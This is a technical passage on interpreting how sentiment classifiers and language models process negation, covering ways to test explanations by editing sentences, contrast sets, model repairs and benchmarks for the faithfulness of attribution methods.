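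Later attention layers worked against the negation by promoting answers associated with the negated word, such as "frog" for "not an amphibian". When the researchers stopped these layers from moving information to the final position, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral. They chose the starting layer that worked best on these same prompts, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Even so, the models had evidently processed many negations correctly before later layers overrode them. A sentiment classifier with the same problem would correctly reverse "fails" but then respond to the word itself.

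Yoon and colleagues describe a somewhat different mechanism, in which the model pays less attention to the words that lead to the original answer and promotes an alternative of the same type, such as "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. The neurons involved tend to promote the same few candidates whatever the model has to exclude. If the candidate they promote most is the excluded answer, the model is especially likely to give it.

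The two accounts differ on whether the model works out what the negated phrase means or mainly suppresses one answer and falls back on another. Part of the difference may come from the prompts. "Not gas" leaves only a few natural alternatives, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities. Two-class sentiment is closer to the first case because "positive" is the only alternative to "negative", but neither study shows which mechanism a model uses for sentiment.

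They agree that the negation is often present but too weak. Yoon and colleagues measured how much attention one important head paid to the words leading to the original answer. When the model handled the negation correctly, "not" reduced this attention from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model failed, "not" reduced it only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Doubling the negation's effect on selected neurons in the failed cases cut the share in which the model repeated its original answer from 100% to 58.6%. Models also repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Similarly, in a recurrent network, negation must have a larger effect to reverse a strongly negative word.

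This diagnosis suggested a way to train the models. Yoon and colleagues took the change that "not" already made to a model's logits and enlarged it:

$$
z_{\mathrm{target}} = z_{\mathrm{original}} + \beta\,(z_{\mathrm{negated}} - z_{\mathrm{original}}), \qquad \beta \geq 1
$$

They chose $\beta$ so that another answer would beat the original, by a larger margin the more confident the model had been, and trained the model to match the result. After Google's Gemma 3 12B was trained this way on one set of factual questions, the share of its answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on new questions from that set and from 47% to 85% on five other sets.

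## Testing an explanation by editing the sentence

Phrase scores, trees and measurements inside the network can all lead to claims such as "never" doesn't reverse the effect of "fails" on a model's prediction. If such a claim is true, we should be able to use it to predict how the model will classify new sentences. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) recommends external checks of this kind, such as an additional experiment, especially when the model or the explanation may be inaccurate. The experiment is easy with a sentiment classifier, because one only has to change a few words and run the model again.

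Editing puts other real words in the sentence, whereas masking does not, so a reader can judge the correct sentiment of the edited version.

### Turning an explanation into a test

Suppose the explanation is that "never" has no effect on "fails" in "it never fails to engage us". A test has four steps:

1. Write down what the explanation predicts for an edited sentence before running it. Here, replacing "never" with an ordinary adverb should hardly change the logit, apart from any difference between the two words' own scores.
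2. Make the smallest edit that tests the prediction, such as "it often fails to engage us".
3. Add a control edit of about the same size that should change nothing, such as replacing "it" with "this". If the control moves the logit as much as the test edit does, the model may just be sensitive to small changes in wording.
4. Repeat the test and the control with other words in the same positions, because the result for one sentence may depend on a quirk of one word.

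It's best to record logits as well as classes. An edit can change the logit a lot without changing the class, and a tiny change in the logit can change the class if the sentence was already close to the boundary.

### "It never fails to engage us"

Arras and colleagues used shorter versions of this sentence to examine their LSTM's error. The network chooses among five classes, and it made these predictions:

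| Text | Prediction |
|---|---|
| "it never fails to engage us" | very negative |
| "engages us" | positive |
| "never engages us" | negative |
| "fails to engage us" | very negative |

Only the first prediction is wrong. The LRP scores for that sentence showed no effect of "never", so the researchers suggested that "fails" had overshadowed it.

The edits rule out some simpler explanations. The network must have learned something about "never", since adding it to "engages us" lowered the prediction by two classes. It also classifies "engages us" as positive.

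But none of the edits varies the strength of "fails", so they don't test the researchers' suggestion. If they are right, "fails to engage us" should stay negative after "never", and it did. But it would also stay negative if the network had never learned to reverse negative words, as its failure on nearly all negated negative words suggests. The class labels can't separate the two explanations either. "Very negative" is the lowest class, so "never" could have raised the score considerably without changing the label. Even if "never" had moved the prediction up two classes, it would only have been neutral.

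A better test would replace "fails" with weaker verbs and keep the rest of the sentence, as in "it never forgets to engage us" and "it never hesitates to engage us". The table shows what the two explanations predict, using invented logits for "positive" in a two-class model:

| Verb | Without "never" | With "never", if "fails" is too strong | With "never", if the model can't reverse negative words |
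|---|---|---|---|
| "fails" | −4.0 | −1.0 | −4.2 |
| "forgets" | −2.0 | +1.0 | −2.2 |
| "hesitates" | −0.5 | +2.5 | −0.7 |

Both models get the original sentence wrong. In one, "never" always adds 3.0 to the logit, which is enough to make the prediction positive for the weaker verbs but not for "fails". In the other, "never" lowers the logit slightly whatever the verb.

The version without "never" is essential because the second model could classify "it never hesitates to engage us" correctly without reversing anything. If it gave "it hesitates to engage us" a logit of +0.3, it would give the version with "never" +0.1. "It never manages to engage us" is a useful check in the opposite direction. It should be negative, so a model that classifies it as positive may have learned to treat "never" followed by "to engage us" as praise, whatever the verb.

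The verbs differ in strength, but "fails" is also probably much more common in film reviews than "forgets", so the network has had more chances to learn it. Testing several verbs, ranked by how negative the model rates each one without "never", would show whether the outcome really follows strength.

### The "must-see" sentence

The other error that Arras and colleagues examined is "ecks this one off your must-see list", which the network classified as very positive. "Ecks" is a pun on "x", so the reviewer is telling readers to cross the film off their lists. The researchers again tried simpler phrases:

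| Text | Prediction |
|---|---|
| "a must-see film" | very positive |
| "neither a must-see film" | very negative |
| "never a must-see film" | very positive |

"Neither" reversed the prediction but "never" didn't, although both were among the five negators that most reliably made positive words negative in this network. So "must-see" isn't too strong for every negator to reverse, but it may still be too strong for "never". Arras and colleagues suggest that the classifier may be biased towards the kinds of constructions it was trained on.

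These edits reveal little about the original error, because the sentence contains no ordinary negator. Its meaning depends on "ecks" and "off", and the network is very unlikely to have learned "ecks" from other reviews. Replacing it with "cross" would show whether the pun was the problem. If the network still rates "cross this one off your must-see list" very positive, a useful comparison is "keep this one on your must-see list". Similar logits would suggest that the prediction depends on "must-see" and not on whether the reader is told to cross the film off the list or keep it on.

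"Neither a must-see film" is also odd English, since "neither" normally needs a "nor". Results from it may not carry over to sentences people write. "Hardly a must-see film" and "not a must-see film" would be better tests.

### A test with 50 verbs

A template makes it easy to repeat an edit. CheckList uses templates to measure how often a model fails at a whole skill, such as handling negation, but a template can also test a single explanation. Here is an invented example for "it never fails to engage us".

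An experimenter can start with 50 verbs such as "amuse", "charm" and "move", and keep only those for which the model calls "it manages to … us" positive. This ensures that the model knows the verbs. The experimenter then runs "it fails to … us" with each remaining verb, inserts "never" before "fails", and counts how many predictions change from negative to positive. As a control, the experimenter inserts "often" instead, which should leave them all negative, and then repeats everything with "forgets" in place of "fails".

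| Verb before "to" | Negative at the start | Positive after adding "never" | Positive after adding "often" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fails" | 50 | 6 (12%) | 1 (2%) |
| "forgets" | 40 | 30 (75%) | 2 (5%) |

Ten of the "forgets" sentences were already positive, so the percentages for that verb are out of 40. "Never" usually reverses "forgets" but rarely reverses "fails", as expected if "fails" is too strong. The control shows that adding an arbitrary adverb seldom changes the prediction. If "never" had rarely changed the prediction for either verb, the better explanation would be that the model hasn't learned to reverse negative words.

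Fifty verbs give only a rough estimate. If 6 of the 50 produce a change, the true rate could be from about 6% to 24%. The difference between 6 changes and 1 could be chance, but the difference between 30 and 2 is too large for that. The uncertainty is greater still if the verbs are so similar that they amount to the same test repeated.

An explanation can hold for every sentence even when only some predictions change, such as 24 out of 50 for "fails". Suppose the logits without "never" range from −3.5 to −0.5 and "never" adds about 2.0 to each. Every sentence that started above −2.0 then becomes positive, but the same effect is too weak to change the prediction for the more negative sentences. If "never" instead adds 5.0 for some verbs and nothing for others, the model has probably learned particular phrases, and one can search the training data for "never fails to" followed by those verbs.

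### Edits that change too much

Even a one-word edit can change several things. Replacing "never" with "always" removes the negation, but "always" may also have its own score, perhaps a positive one from phrases like "always a pleasure". Trying several replacements, such as "often", "usually" and "sometimes", makes the result less likely to depend on any one of them. In a CNN, it's best to keep the number of words the same so that the other words stay in the same windows.

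An edit can also unintentionally change the correct label. "It never hesitates to engage us" sounds less enthusiastic than "it never fails to engage us", and some readers may find it neutral. A few people should therefore label the edited sentences without seeing the model's predictions, just as they would check the label of the original misclassified sentence.

An edit that has the predicted result is weak evidence for an explanation if a rival explanation predicts the same result. It helps to write down the main rival first and look for a sentence for which the two explanations predict different results.

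### Contrast sets and counterfactual edits

Researchers have also collected edited examples on a larger scale. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) defines a contrast set as a group of examples that closely resemble one test example but usually have a different correct answer. A model is consistent on the set only if it classifies the original and every edited version correctly.

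The researchers rewrote 488 IMDB reviews once each. BERT was 93.8% accurate on the original test reviews and 84.2% on the rewritten ones, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of the pairs. The rewritten reviews weren't harder for people. When team members classified a sample that others had rewritten, they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the new versions.

BERT's two error rates, 6.2% and 15.8%, add up to almost exactly 22.2%, the share of pairs with at least one error. If both rates cover the same reviews, BERT hardly ever got both versions of a review wrong. In nearly all the failed pairs, it must therefore have predicted the same label for both versions, even though the rewriting had reversed the correct label.

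That shows BERT missed something, but it doesn't identify what BERT missed. In one example, the editor changed the premise from "promising" to "perfect" and the gags from "copious" to "hilarious", and removed the statement that the film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience. Testing an explanation involving "fails" would require making these changes one at a time.

Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's predictions while writing a contrast set, because the set would then reflect that model's peculiarities. This matters less when the aim is to explain one model's error, since its peculiarities are the subject. But it's still a good idea to finish the list of sentences before seeing any results, to avoid stopping at the first edit that fits the explanation. They also warn that contrast sets can reveal a fault but can't prove that there is none. Similarly, a failed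 prediction is stronger evidence against an explanation than a successful one is for it.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected similar edits mainly for training. They asked crowd workers to revise IMDB reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and changing nothing unnecessarily. A bidirectional LSTM trained on 1,707 original reviews was 79.3% accurate on original reviews but 55.7% on revised ones, while BERT scored 87.4% and 82.2%.

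The LSTM's low score doesn't show that it failed to combine words, because the score of a linear classifier, which doesn't model interactions between words, fell just as far, from 80.0% to 51.0%. Linear classifiers had learned to treat "romantic" as positive and "horror" as negative, and the workers had no reason to change those words. An edit can therefore fail to change a model's prediction because the model relies on words elsewhere in the text. This is less of a problem in a six-word sentence than in a full review.

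There is often no single smallest edit. When two workers revised the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average. The overlap was 41.6% for texts of up to 50 words and 16.2% for the longest ones. BERT could also distinguish revised from original reviews with 77.3% accuracy, so a model's errors on revised reviews may come partly from the style of the edits.

*Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) argues that testing a model on another domain is generally more informative than testing it on edited reviews for sentiment, where real data from many domains are available. That is reasonable advice for estimating how well a model will work in practice, but it's less useful for finding the cause of an error, because a new domain changes the vocabulary, length and style of the text at once.

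*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes Polyjuice, a program that writes edits using a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on earlier collections of edits. It writes variations of a sentence without reference to the classifier, and the user then keeps those that change the classifier's prediction the most. This is a good way to find suspicious words, but it can't test an explanation because the filter discards the edits that had no effect. A test requires the share of all the variations that changed the prediction.

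### Repairing the model as a test

Editing the model is another way to test an explanation. If the explanation identifies the cause of an error, training aimed at that cause should fix similar errors and leave other predictions mostly unchanged. This test also needs a control, because almost any additional training will fix some errors.

Kaushik and colleagues included such a control. Adding 1,707 revised reviews to the training data raised the LSTM's accuracy on revised test reviews from 55.7% to 92.0%, while adding the same number of ordinary reviews raised it only to 59.6%. The benefit therefore came from the revisions and not from having more data. Learning the workers' style may explain part of the benefit, but not all of it, since the LSTM trained on revised reviews also did better on Yelp reviews (86.2%, compared with 78.0% for the control).

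Qian and colleagues aimed more directly at negation. At each word, their LSTM predicts the sentiment of the text it has read so far. When the word is a negator $m$, they take the prediction at the neighbouring word, $p_{t-1}$, and transform it with a matrix $T_m$ that the network learns for that negator. They then penalise the network if its prediction at the negator, $p_t$, is too far from the result:

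$$
L_t = \max\big(0,\; D(p_t,\, \mathrm{softmax}(T_m\, p_{t-1})) - M\big)
$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and $M$ is the largest difference that is not penalized. In a bidirectional network, the penalty uses whichever neighbouring word fits better. Intensifiers have a similar penalty, and there are two more, one for sentiment words and one for words without sentiment.

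The researchers then removed one penalty at a time and measured accuracy, in percent, on the sentences that it was meant to help:

| Training | Negators, two classes | Negators, SST | Intensifiers, two classes | Intensifiers, SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 72.0 | 39.8 | 83.2 | 48.8 |
| All except the matching penalty | 74.2 | 41.6 | 85.2 | 50.0 |
| All penalties | 78.5 | 44.4 | 87.1 | 53.2 |

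The negation penalty accounts for 4.3 of the 6.5 points gained on negated sentences in the two-class data and 2.8 of the 4.6 points on SST. This supports the idea that the plain LSTM's errors on these sentences came from how it handled negators.

It's less clear whether the penalty fixed much else. Removing it lowered accuracy on the whole test sets by 0.9 points for two classes and 1.0 point for SST. Negated sentences make up about 14% of the test data, so they account for only about 0.6 and 0.4 points of those losses. The penalty may have helped with other sentences, or the rest may be chance variation between training runs. The results also don't show whether the penalty works for double negatives such as "never fails", because the researchers didn't report them separately.

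Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, built a repair from CD. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), compares the CD score $\beta(x_S)$ of a chosen group of words $S$ with a target $e_S$ that the user supplies. It adds the difference to the usual training error:

$$
\text{total error} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_S) - e_S \big\rVert_1
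$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation matters relative to the prediction. A target of zero teaches the network to ignore the words.

To test this on SST, Rieger and colleagues deliberately created faults with known causes. They changed the training sentences so that certain words revealed the label, and tested an LSTM on sentences where those words no longer did. CDEP used a target of zero for these words:

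| Words that revealed the label in training | Accuracy without CDEP | Accuracy with CDEP |
|---|---|---|
| "text" and "video", inserted at random | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "the" and "a" | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "he" and "she" | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The last row covers only test sentences that contain the pronouns. Accuracy didn't change on sentences without them, so the repair fixed the intended errors without any other measured effect, as one would hope after a correct diagnosis. But these faults involved single words that the network should have ignored, whereas a network that misreads "never fails" needs to learn how the two words interact. CDEP can also penalise the scores of phrases and interactions, though the experiments on SST didn't test this.

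Evidence that such a repair worked has to come from predictions on new sentences. Training pushes the CD scores directly towards their targets, so better scores alone don't show that the network handles negation any better.

Training on edited sentences to fix one kind of error can also make a model worse at handling others. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on one type of edit and tested it on others. When the task was to answer yes/no questions about a passage, training on edits that added or removed negation raised accuracy on other negation edits from 62.6% to 72.9%, but lowered it from 65.8% to 63.2% on edits that replaced individual words and from 69.0% to 66.7% on edits that replaced short phrases. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, training on edits that inserted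 words lowered accuracy on negation edits from 69.3% to 55.0%. Joshi and He explain that a model may learn to rely on whatever the edits changed and neglect other useful evidence. Neither task is sentiment classification, but the risk is similar. A sentiment model that sees many new examples of "never" making a sentence positive may start to read "never engages us" as positive.

The LSTM may label "it never fails to engage us" negative because it hasn't learned to reverse negative words, or because "never" reverses weaker words but "fails" is too strong. Training it on phrases such as "never dull" and "never drags" would help distinguish these explanations. The original sentence should improve if the first is right, but much less if the second is right. In the second case, using CDEP to make the score of "fails" less negative should correct the sentence. The added training data should exclude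 "never fails", because many examples of it would probably fix the error whatever its cause. "Fails to engage us" would have to stay negative after either repair. Each repair would also need several training runs and a control with the same number of ordinary sentences.

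## Judging whether an explanation method can be trusted

Edits and repairs test one explanation at a time. Someone with hundreds of errors to explain can't check every explanation this way and has to rely partly on the method that produced the explanations. Researchers have tested such methods by applying them to networks whose workings are known, deleting the words that a method ranks highest, showing explanations to people, and scrambling the network. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

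### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it seems reasonable to a human reader. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg drew this distinction, and recent work such as *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) still builds on it. Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds a third quality, utility, which is whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals, such as deciding when to rely on the model.

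A faithful explanation is also plausible when a model is right for sensible reasons, but it may seem implausible when the model is wrong. The invented model B gives "not bad" a logit of −2.3 for "positive" because "not" has almost no effect on "bad", and masking correctly gives "not" a score of only −0.3. A reader who knows what "not" means might find a large positive score more convincing, but that score would describe model A. Tests that rely on people to judge whether an explanation seems good are therefore least reliable for wrong predictions.

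### Adding and subtracting numbers

An explanation method can be tested without human judgement on a task where the correct scores are known. Arras and colleagues trained small LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence of pairs. One number in each pair is 0, and only the two non-zero numbers that come first in their pair count. For example, the sequence (0, 0.8), (0.7, 0), (0, 0.5), (0.6, 0) has the difference 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and the correct scores for its four steps are 0, 0.7, 0 and −0.6.

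The researchers trained 50 LSTMs for each task, each with a single hidden unit and almost no error on longer test sequences. They then measured the correlation between each method's scores and the two numbers, and the share of the total score that went to the two relevant steps. The correlation with the second number should be 100% for addition and −100% for subtraction.

| Method | Addition: first, second number | Subtraction: first, second number | Subtraction: share on the right steps |
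|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 99.96%, 99.95% | 97.9%, −98.8% | 98.3% |
| LRP | 99.995%, 99.995% | 98.5%, −99.3% | 99.3% |
| Masking | 99.99%, 99.99% | 99.0%, −69.0% | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.997%, 99.997% | −25.9%, −50.0% | 49.4% |

All four methods succeed on addition, which a network can do without tracking the order of the numbers. Subtraction requires the LSTM to use its gates to keep track of which number came first, and masking and CD fail on it. Arras and colleagues suggest that masking fails because the training examples always contained two relevant numbers, so the network handles inputs with one missing poorly. They suspect that CD fails because the gates are close to 0 or 1, where CD's way of dividing a squashing function's output among its inputs becomes inaccurate.

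LRP succeeds only with the rule that assigns all of a product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. The three alternative rules fail even on addition, with correlations between 1% and 51%.

Arras and colleagues call the task a necessary but not sufficient test. Its main limitation for studying negation is that the answer is still a sum. Once the order is known, the first number adds to the answer and the second subtracts from it, and neither changes the other's effect. Gradient times input is exact for such a function, so its success here doesn't guarantee that it will work on a sentiment classifier. The task also can't show whether a method would find the interaction in "not bad".

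### Networks built by hand

In the arithmetic tasks, we know the correct answers but not how the network computes them. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) removed this uncertainty by setting every weight of several LSTMs by hand. One task is to decide whether a string of letters contains certain pairs in order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. Hao built two networks for this task, one that counts letters and pairs and another that steps through a fixed set of states. Both classify every string correctly.

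The string "aacb" contains the pair "a" and "b", and the "c" doesn't affect the answer. In the counting network, LRP gave "b" a positive score but gave nothing to the "a" in the pair. An "a" affects the count only by making a later "b" add to it, much as "not" can act by changing what "good" adds. LRP can therefore pass the subtraction test and still miss a word that acts only by changing another word's effect.

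Masking gave both "a"s a score of 0, because removing one leaves the other to complete the pair. If a review makes the same complaint twice, masking could likewise give both mentions a score of 0.

The network with states was harder to explain. Gradient times input and LRP scored only the last letter of the string, although the network's answer depended on earlier letters too. Hao measured the damage by removing the highest-scoring letter, computing new scores and repeating until the string contained none of the pairs. The lower the percentage of letters removed, the better the method:

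| Method | Counting network | Network with states |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Masking | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The best explanation method for one network was close to random for the other. In practice, nobody knows which kind of computation a trained LSTM has learned, so Hao advises treating explanation scores with skepticism.

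LRP also had a problem in a network that counts letters to determine whether a string has more "a"s than "b"s. When the first part of the string has equal numbers of each, the count returns to 0, and LRP passes no relevance back to any of those letters. Hao varied how fully the gates opened. Among networks with 100% accuracy, the share of strings with these zero scores ranged from 22% to 99.8%. If praise and criticism early in a review cancel out in an LSTM's memory, LRP may likewise give both scores near zero.

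Hand-built networks with one input per letter may be quite unlike a sentiment classifier with 300-number word vectors, so these failures don't show how often the methods go wrong in practice. Hao didn't test contextual decomposition.

### Known answers for interactions

The same idea works for interaction scores. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained LSTMs to 100% accuracy on artificial languages. A network can do this only by learning the language's rule, so the researchers knew which symbols had to interact. In one language, the first two symbols must be identical. In another, round and square brackets must match, as in "([])".

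They then checked where the required interaction came in each method's ranking. If $\Gamma_i$ contains the interaction scores of symbol $i$ with all $N$ symbols, and $R(\Gamma_i)_j$ is the rank of symbol $j$ among them, from 0 for the lowest to $N-1$ for the highest, the average relative rank over the set $\mathcal{I}$ of required pairs is

$$
\mathrm{ARR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|} \sum_{(i,j)\in \mathcal{I}} \frac{R(\Gamma_i)_j}{N-1}
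$$

A perfect method scores 1, and a random one averages about 0.5. The researchers also applied the methods to a RoBERTa model trained to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. For this test, they assumed that each word should interact most with the word it depends on in a parser's analysis.

| Method | Identical symbols: zeros | Identical symbols: sampled | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: swapped | English: zeros | English: padding |
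|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking both together | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The column headings show what filler replaces missing symbols. "Sampled" means averaging over correct strings, and "swapped" means replacing each bracket with the other type. The choice of filler affects the results more than the choice of method. The Shapley interaction index barely beats chance on brackets when the filler is a vector of zeros, the usual choice for sentiment classifiers, but it is perfect with swapped brackets.

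But zeros were among the best fillers for English. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that success on a small artificial task may not carry over to natural language, which they call the attribution generalisation problem. The English results are also hard to interpret, because RoBERTa may not combine words the way a parser does.

Masking both symbols together does well on the artificial languages, probably because a single bracket means nothing on its own. Sentiment words do have effects of their own, and then this approach breaks down. Janizek and colleagues give the example

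$$
f = x_1 + x_2 + 0.1\,x_3 x_4
$$

with all four inputs equal to 1. The only interaction is between $x_3$ and $x_4$, but removing them lowers the output by just 0.1, while removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ lowers it by 2. Removing "truly horrible" from a review can likewise have a large effect even if the two words don't interact. This is why Janizek and colleagues removed interactions from the simulated labels instead of removing inputs, in the experiment that ranked Integrated Hessians near the top.

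None of these studies planted an interaction in a sentiment classifier. One could do so by adding to SST's training sentences a made-up word that reverses the sentiment of the next word, and training until the model handles it almost perfectly. A good method should then give the made-up word a positive interaction with "bad" and a negative one with "good". This would test the interaction's sign as well as its rank, using real sentiment words and the intended filler.

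### Deleting the highest-scoring words

For an ordinary classifier, the most common test is to delete the words that a method considers most important and see how far the prediction moves. Chen and colleagues compared HEDGE with other methods using two such measures. The first, AOPC (the area over the perturbation curve), deletes the top $k$ percent of the words and averages the fall in the probability of the predicted class:

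$$
\mathrm{AOPC}(k) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \big( p_i - q_i \big)
$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability for the $i$-th of $N$ texts, and $q_i$ is the probability for the same text without its top words. The second measure, called log-odds, replaces the top $r$ percent with padding instead and averages the change in the logarithm of the probability:

$$
\text{log-odds}(r) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \big( \ln q_i - \ln p_i \big)
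$$

With $k = r = 20$, a 20-word sentence loses four words. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.45 either way, the sentence contributes 0.45 to AOPC and −0.69 to log-odds. A good method has a high AOPC and a low log-odds score. Each cell below gives AOPC first and log-odds second:

| Method | LSTM, SST | LSTM, IMDB | CNN, SST | CNN, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458, −0.466 | 0.783, −1.873 | 0.494, −0.567 | 0.719, −1.144 |
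| SampleShapley | 0.450, −0.454 | 0.757, −1.597 | 0.487, −0.550 | 0.707, −1.108 |
| LIME | 0.444, −0.449 | 0.764, −1.810 | 0.473, −0.542 | 0.691, −1.091 |
| Masking one word | 0.441, −0.443 | 0.630, −1.409 | 0.434, −0.448 | 0.598, −0.806 |
| L-Shapley | 0.431, −0.436 | 0.637, −1.463 | 0.425, −0.459 | 0.623, −0.950 |
| C-Shapley | 0.423, −0.425 | 0.629, −1.427 | 0.415, −0.446 | 0.613, −0.928 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.384, −0.382 | 0.495, −1.190 | – | – |
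| KernelSHAP | 0.360, −0.361 | 0.542, −1.261 | 0.387, −0.423 | 0.464, −0.727 |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on variations of one text, and the four methods with "Shapley" or "SHAP" in their names estimate Shapley values. HEDGE has the best score in every column, though on SST its AOPC is less than 0.01 higher than SampleShapley's. Masking one word at a time does better than HEDGE when the test deletes only a few words.

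Chen and colleagues' description of contextual decomposition as the worst method at identifying important words is true for IMDB but not for SST, where KernelSHAP does worse on both measures (an AOPC of 0.360 against 0.384).

The table provides little evidence about HEDGE's trees. The researchers ranked words by the bottom row of the tree, so the test didn't use the cuts or the phrase scores. The LSTM also classified 84% of the SST test sentences correctly, so most of the evidence comes from correct predictions.

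### Deletion on misclassified sentences

Arras and colleagues tested wrong predictions separately from correct ones, using the 1,849 SST test sentences with at least ten words. In the sentences that their LSTM misclassified, they deleted up to three words, starting with those that counted most against the true class, and measured how much accuracy rose. In the correctly classified sentences, they started with the words that counted most in favour of the true class and measured how much accuracy fell. They scaled the results so that random deletion scores 0 and masking with probabilities scores 100.

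| Method | Correct sentences | Wrong sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, probabilities | 100 | 100 |
| Masking, logits | 96 | 50 |
| LRP | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |

Several methods perform nearly equally on sentences the model classifies correctly but differ on those it misclassifies, so a ranking based on correct predictions may not hold for errors. The squared gradient does worse than chance because it gives its lowest scores to unimportant words such as "the", not to words that count against the true class.

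The test removes words, as masking does, so it favours masking, especially the version based on probabilities. LRP explains a logit, so its score of 49 is best compared with the 50 for masking with logits. LRP therefore finds the relevant words about as well as masking does, without running the model separately for each word.

Like masking, both deletion tests feed the network unnatural text. If the prediction changes when "it never fails to engage us" becomes "it never to engage us", the cause may be the missing word or the broken grammar. Hao's letter strings avoid this problem because a string with a letter removed is still an ordinary string. Another remedy is to retrain the network on texts with the important words removed, but this tests a different network from the one that made the error.

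### Measures that disagree

Deletion tests also have trouble with interactions. Two measures from the ERASER benchmark, a collection of tests for explanations, show why. They apply to explanations that pick out a set of important words. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's score when only those words remain, and should be low. Comprehensiveness is the fall when only those words are missing, and should be high. The original measures use probabilities, but logits give the same ranking in this example, where model A reads "not bad" as positive with a logit of 1.0:

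| Words picked out | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5 | 1.0 − (−2.0) = 3.0 |
| "not" and "bad" | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 |

The pair of "not" and the negative word scores better than "not" alone on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness, which resembles AOPC. It scores worse, despite correctly capturing the whole interaction, because deleting both words also removes the negative word whose effect "not" was counteracting.

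Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures: sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. They argue that the term "faithful" leaves several choices open, including what claim about the model the explanation expresses and which altered inputs are relevant to that claim. Anyone who reports a faithfulness score therefore has to justify the choice of measure by the purpose of the explanation.

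Infidelity is the most useful of the three for studying interactions. It measures how well an explanation predicts the model's response to altered inputs. For word scores $\phi_i$ and randomly chosen sets $M$ of masked words, it is

$$
\mathrm{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_M \Big[ \Big( \sum_{i \in M} \phi_i - \big[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus M})\big] \Big)^2 \Big]
$$

Removing "not" lowers model A's logit by 3.0, removing "bad" lowers it by 1.5, and removing both lowers it by 1.0. No two word scores that simply add up can match all three falls. If the three cases count equally, the best scores are 1.83 for "not" and 0.33 for "bad", and each prediction is still off by 1.17. An explanation with scores of −0.5 for "not", −2.0 for "bad" and 3.5 for their interaction predicts all three falls exactly. For instance, removing "not" also removes the interaction, so the logit falls by −0.5 + 3.5 = 3.0.

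If adding an interaction reduces the error, that is direct evidence that the interaction exists. Tsang and colleagues used this to show that their LSTM was not just adding up words. The result still depends on the filler that replaces the masked words. An explanation with more terms can also fit the masked sentences better by chance, so it's best to calculate the error on masked versions that the method hasn't used.

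Sun's thesis includes a framework for comparing explanations made of single words, pairs of words and pairs of longer spans. If such a comparison tests explanations by deleting the words they select from the text, it should delete the same number of words for each explanation. Ten pairs can contain 20 words, and deleting 20 words will nearly always affect the prediction more than deleting ten.

### Testing whether a phrase belongs together

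Chen and colleagues invented the cohesion score to test phrases instead of words. They take the most important phrase in an explanation, remove its words from the sentence and put each one back at a random position. They do this 100 times per sentence and average the fall in the probability of the predicted class. If the model depends on how the words in the phrase combine, scattering them should lower the probability.

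| Method and model | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| HEDGE, LSTM | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| ACD, LSTM | 0.015 | 0.038 |
| HEDGE, CNN | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| HEDGE, BERT | 0.124 | 0.103 |

HEDGE beats ACD on the LSTM, but on SST the difference is half a percentage point of probability. Phrase length could explain that difference, because scattering a long phrase disturbs more of the sentence. Comparing the results with those for random phrases of the same length would help rule this out.

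Cohesion scores differ far more between models than between methods. Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT makes more use of context than the LSTM and CNN. A low score can therefore also result from the model. If an LSTM doesn't use the link between "never" and "fails", scattering these words should hardly change its output, and a faithful explanation that displays the phrase will have low cohesion. This makes the score more informative for comparing methods on the same model and sentences.

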